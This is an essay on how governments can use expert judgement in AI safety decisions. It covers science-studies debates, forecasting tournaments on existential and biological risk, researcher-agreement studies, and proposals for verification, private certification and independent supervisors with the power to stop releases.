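In 2002 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, that people with the relevant expertise should settle technical questions. Other sociologists had spent decades showing how much judgement and negotiation go into scientific facts. Collins and Evans accepted most of that work, but thought it left no way to explain why an expert's opinion should count for more than a layperson's.

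Collins and Evans wanted to pick experts by experience, not by qualifications. Their favourite example came from research by Brian Wynne. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. Government scientists assumed the soil was clay and expected the sheep to be clean within weeks. But the hills were peat, which keeps caesium available to the grass, and some farms remained under restrictions until 2012. The farmers knew things about the land and the animals that the scientists needed and mostly ignored. Collins and Evans therefore counted the farmers as experts, even without certificates, but not a shopper who was merely worried about lamb.

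Applied to AI, this would let in a self-taught hacker who is good at getting round a model's safeguards, and it might keep out some professors. A survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts with excellent technical skills had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least about these concepts worried least about catastrophe. Knowledge may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about safety.

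Collins and Evans separated the technical phase of a decision from the political one. In a 2017 book they proposed a committee, called the Owls, to tell politicians what the experts agree on and how firmly. Politicians would still make the decision, and could overrule the experts as long as they did so openly and didn't misreport the advice.

Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, published replies in 2003. Jasanoff objected that the public takes part in technical decisions to keep experts' power in check, so asking what knowledge the public brings misses the point. Wynne objected that Collins and Evans took the technical question as given. He argued that before anyone can answer "is it safe?", somebody has to decide what "it" is and which harms count, and that this decision is political.

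An older British dispute over the weedkiller 2,4,5-T shows what Wynne meant. Farmworkers wanted a ban, and the government's advisers answered that the product was safe if people used it as directed. The workers replied that farm conditions often made this impossible. Better toxicology would not have ended the argument, because the workers' objection was about how the chemical was used in practice. Like the advisers, a developer that calls a model safe with its filters switched on is assuming conditions of use that may not hold.

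### One claim, taken apart

Suppose a developer announces: "This model cannot materially help build a biological weapon." Nearly every word needs a decision before anyone can test it.

"This model" could mean the version customers use, which refuses dangerous requests, or the same model after someone has bypassed the refusals or stolen the weights. Specialists can test both versions, but they can't tell the public which one the promise ought to cover.

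Collins and Evans's argument is strongest on "help", because researchers can measure it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* describes a randomised trial in 2025 in which the research group Active Site tested how access to AI models affected novices' ability to do molecular biology in a real laboratory. Whether the novices did better is a factual question that votes and petitions can't settle. But studying novices was a choice, and a trial on beginners wouldn't detect whether a model that is useless to them might still save a trained virologist six months.

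No trial can prove that a model cannot help novices carry out a dangerous task. If 60 novices try a task with the model's help and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about three in 60, or 5%, at the usual 95% confidence, by the statisticians' "rule of three". Lowering that upper limit to one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 novices, all of whom fail. The trial would also have to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous task. And as Ord and colleagues argued about the Large Hadron Collider, the chance that a risk estimate rests on flawed reasoning can matter more than the estimated risk itself.

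The remaining term is "materially". *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. According to the abstract of the study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

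The same two numbers can sound alarming or mild:

- The risk is five times as high.
- In 98.5% of years, no such epidemic happens.
- Over ten years, the chance of at least one epidemic rises from about 3% to about 14%.
- The extra 1.2 percentage points mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

All four statements follow from the experts' figures if the risk stays constant from year to year, but a government can't determine from them whether the increase is material. The figures are also guesses about AI models in general, so they don't show how much risk one more model would add.

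Different forums could therefore settle different parts of the claim. The UK AI Security Institute could run the trial, or the AI Office could pay outside specialists to do it. A court could decide whether the developer ran the tests it described. Campaigners and the press could check the announcement against the company's safety framework, but they probably couldn't check the trial itself, because a detailed account of where the novices got stuck would help an attacker. A legislature, perhaps after a citizens' assembly, should decide what "materially" means and who wins if the trial is inconclusive. At present the developer mostly decides those questions too. Even the EU's code of practice leaves each company to define which risks it considers acceptable.

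Jasanoff and Wynne are right that the political choices come first, and that experts often make them unnoticed while designing a test. The split between technical and political questions can still be useful, because a regulator could publish the choices before the trial: which version of the model, which participants, and how much extra success counts as material help. Researchers would then measure the results, and nobody could change the pass mark afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues want outside reviewers to work this way, as medical researchers do when they register in advance what will count as success. They also want a company that calls a system safe to have to say what would show it to be unsafe.

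### How good is expert judgement?

An experiment can measure how much AI helps someone in a laboratory. But to judge whether AI will cause a catastrophe, a forum has to rely on experts' judgement, and the experts disagree sharply. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield (2026), a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, asks whom governments should believe. She points out that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared computer science's highest prize for the same line of research, yet Bengio and Hinton are sure that AI could end humanity and LeCun is sure that this is ridiculous.

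The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. Participants made forecasts, exchanged written arguments and could revise their answers, and the organisers paid bonuses to those who were persuasive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

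The two groups were furthest apart on AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A legislature willing to accept a chance of up to 1% would have to stop AI development if it believed the experts, but could let it continue if it believed the superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither group had materially changed the other's mind. Some participants later blamed the format, in which they waited days for a written reply from somebody they had never met. Others suspected that team loyalty was the reason.

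The "experts" were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out. The form of the question can also affect the answers. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("one in so many") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The researchers guessed that the effect would be smaller among practised forecasters.

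One hope for the tournament was that its short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. Experts and superforecasters had both badly underestimated AI progress. Experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%, but AI achieved one in July 2025. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule predicting that nothing would change. Forecasters who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly.

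The tournament shows that intelligent people with time and a financial incentive can discuss the danger and still disagree about it. It can't establish who was right, and its AI estimates are four years old and predate the release of ChatGPT.

New evidence may not close the gap quickly either. In a follow-up project, the institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical, and asked them which near-future events would change their minds. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe this century differed by about 20 percentage points. One of the best tests they came up with was expected to narrow this gap by about one point, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. They were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction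 or some other severe decline in human numbers or well-being, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, which is most of what matters to a regulator deciding about next year's model.

By contrast, the forecasters who predicted Active Site's trial moved noticeably closer together in their estimates of biological risk after seeing its results and one another's forecasts. Closer agreement doesn't mean their estimates were accurate, and the trial used models from mid-2025, which are now old. But it suggests that experts are more useful to a forum that can give them experimental results to examine.

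#### Who saw the last two years coming?

The writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts of recent AI progress in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. AI experts did better than the public and the superforecasters but still underestimated progress. In a December 2024 survey, for example, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026.

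The most accurate forecasters Todd found were people who sell AI and had seen unreleased models, which is awkward for anyone who wants a disinterested judge. But Todd scored predictions about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, and nobody can yet score predictions about catastrophes. A chief executive who correctly predicts how capable a model will be may still misjudge whether it is safe. Todd also chose which forecasts to examine, and some of them were his own. His results are still evidence against the assumption that a forum can discount warnings about the speed of AI progress because the companies have an interest in hype.

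#### Agreement among safety researchers

Perhaps a forum should ask safety researchers rather than AI researchers in general. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how much safety researchers agree on which of two research proposals is better, a much easier question than the probability of extinction. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal from one to five, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

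Before the discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone did not raise that figure. Agreement reached 68% only when the researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, which happened in 65 of 353 comparisons. The final benchmark also required a gap of at least two points between the proposals, which left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that human researchers agree on those pairs 77% of the time.

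The 77% therefore applies to the clearest cases, which the team had selected because people were likely to agree on them. It is also an estimate of agreement, which doesn't show that the judgments were correct. But the method may understate what experts can do. A reader of a post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and anyone assessing a dangerous model would take much longer. Judging whether an idea is promising also differs from judging whether a safeguard works, because experts can test a safeguard by trying to break it.

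One confident witness is weak evidence about AI safety, and so is a show of hands. A forum could still learn from the method by having several experts judge separately, making them argue, and asking each how sure they are before counting. A court or regulator should also be suspicious when told that "the experts" agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe. Germany's constitutional court could point to an overwhelming majority of physicists in the collider case, but no judge could honestly claim a similar majority on AI.

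### Three ways to give experts some authority

If expert judgement is useful but unreliable, a government needs a way to use it without automatically deferring to it. Three recent proposals differ mainly in who employs the experts and what happens when the experts object.

The first approach keeps the developer in charge of safety and lets the state check its claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had requested after his veto, called this "trust but verify". In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others to putting the idea into practice. They argue that companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so companies should design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. Governments may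 entrench bad rules if they act too early and may be too late if they wait, and a law that mainly produces evidence is a way out of this dilemma.

California's SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to test a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without compulsory outside checks, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. If a developer published a summary saying that its model gives no material help with biological weapons, California's Office of Emergency Services would have no laboratory to test that claim.

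Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors largely concede this. They call SB 53 a first step and say that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Other states have copied the law. Illinois has gone further and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Whether these audits help will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic showed.

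#### Private certifiers

A second approach is to pay private experts, licensed by government, to do the checking. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a single government regulator could adapt fast enough. He proposes that governments authorise several competing private bodies. A developer that chose to join one would have to meet a higher standard of care. In return, people could not sue it for harm its customers did by misusing its models. Certification would cover the whole company rather than each model, because models change almost weekly and any threshold soon goes out of date.

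Hadfield has long argued for a similar scheme called regulatory markets, which she developed in 2019 with Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, whereas in Ball's scheme oversight is optional. The government would set the results that the regulators must achieve. This division fits the biological weapons claim fairly well, because a legislature could decide how much extra risk is material and the private regulators could compete to find the best way to measure it.

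Any such market gives developers a reason to shop for the most lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Ball says his proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and a government that licenses certifiers can also close them down. But the threat of closure works best when mistakes show quickly, and a careless certifier of pandemic risk could have a perfect record for ten years.

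Ball would also reward developers who join by shielding them from liability when customers misuse their models. This would cover a terrorist using a certified model to make a weapon, so the victims of a wrong certificate might have nobody solvent to sue. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, suggest a less drastic bargain modelled on nuclear power. Since 1957, a US law has capped what the nuclear industry pays after an accident and ensured that there is insurance money to pay it. They would offer AI developers something comparable in return for certification by a federal body. They also point out that voluntary safety standards can already count in court, because American judges ask what reasonable practice would have been. A complete shield would remove this pressure to follow the standards from the companies that obtained it.

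Hadfield has also proposed a national register of frontier models, which would help with any of these schemes. She suggested it in 2023 with the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the publisher Tim O'Reilly. Developers would confidentially tell the government how they had trained and tested a model and what they knew about its dangers. Businesses would be barred from buying unregistered models, so the government could halt a model's commercial use by suspending its registration. Officials would know which companies to question when one developer discovers a new danger, though they could not tell from a model's registration whether it is dangerous.

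#### A supervisor who can say stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop belong to different groups. They would give the last two to the same group. An independent team would work inside each laboratory with an employee's access, as METR has begun to do at Anthropic, but it could also halt three actions: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, and letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment. All participating companies would pay into a common fund, so no company would pay its own supervisor. A worried supervisor would go first to a named manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

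For the biological weapons claim, only this one of the three designs would let the person who sees a bad trial result stop the release. It is also much closer to what Wills means by supervision than giving evaluators a desk and the right to publish.

Its weakness is that it would begin as a contract. A company facing a stop that would set its work back by years could withdraw or move the work abroad, as Rosenbacke and colleagues admit. They answer that a contract would build expertise while legislators write a law, and that the stops on training and release should take effect only once a set number of developers have signed. New York's banks had such an agreement before the United States had a central bank. They examined one another through their clearing house and could expel a member that failed.

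Even a supervisor with legal powers might not use them in time, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank. Switzerland's financial regulator likewise never took its most drastic measure against Credit Suisse, which collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore make supervisors record every decision not to act, so that somebody can review it. This is a good idea, though a reviewer will find it easier to criticise inaction after a disaster than before one. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

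Jasanoff and Wynne would point out that whoever writes "above a set capability" into the list of actions decides how much danger the public must accept. If the supervisors write it, a few dozen specialists will make that choice for everyone. A legislature could instead write the list, leave the supervisor to judge whether a model has passed the threshold, and let the company appeal to a court that asks the supervisor for its reasons. This would be slower than leaving everything to experts, and the threshold would often be out of date, but people who disliked it would know which legislators to vote out.

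### The same few people

All of these schemes need experts who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies that make them. The Carnegie report's notes on contributors show how hard it is to meet both conditions. The report had 13 authors and five advisers. By the time it appeared, Cuéllar had joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser who had proposed the private certifiers, had joined OpenAI. Michael Chen had moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports under SB 53. Two more authors were working for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

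The report discloses these moves and states that the people concerned worked on it before they moved. Nothing suggests that anyone wrote with a future employer in mind, and a state with too few specialists should want moves like Chen's. But the overlap among contributors is remarkable. Cuéllar helped lead the California report that came up with "trust but verify", proposed the register of models with Hadfield, and then contributed to the Carnegie guide before moving to a company that all three proposals would regulate. A government that wanted a second opinion on one of these proposals might well end up asking someone who helped write another.

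The researchers in this pool are also new to the field. The ten whom Baig and colleagues recruited for their experience had between six months and four years of it. AI can't yet make up for the shortage of researchers. The best model they tested matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before a supervisor can take a job at a laboratory. This would make supervisors more independent, but fewer people would apply, because specialists could earn far more at a company and would have to wait before joining one. Public bodies could partly compensate by paying better and training their own staff. Collins and Evans distinguish people who can contribute to a field from people who have learned enough to discuss it seriously with those who do. Officials and judges need only the second kind of expertise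 to notice when an answer is evasive, and they can acquire it without working for a developer.

Outsiders can't acquire expertise without something to study. Hadfield notes that only AI companies' employees, who are bound to secrecy, can answer some of the most important questions about frontier models. An academic who wants to learn the subject properly often has to take a job at one of these companies.
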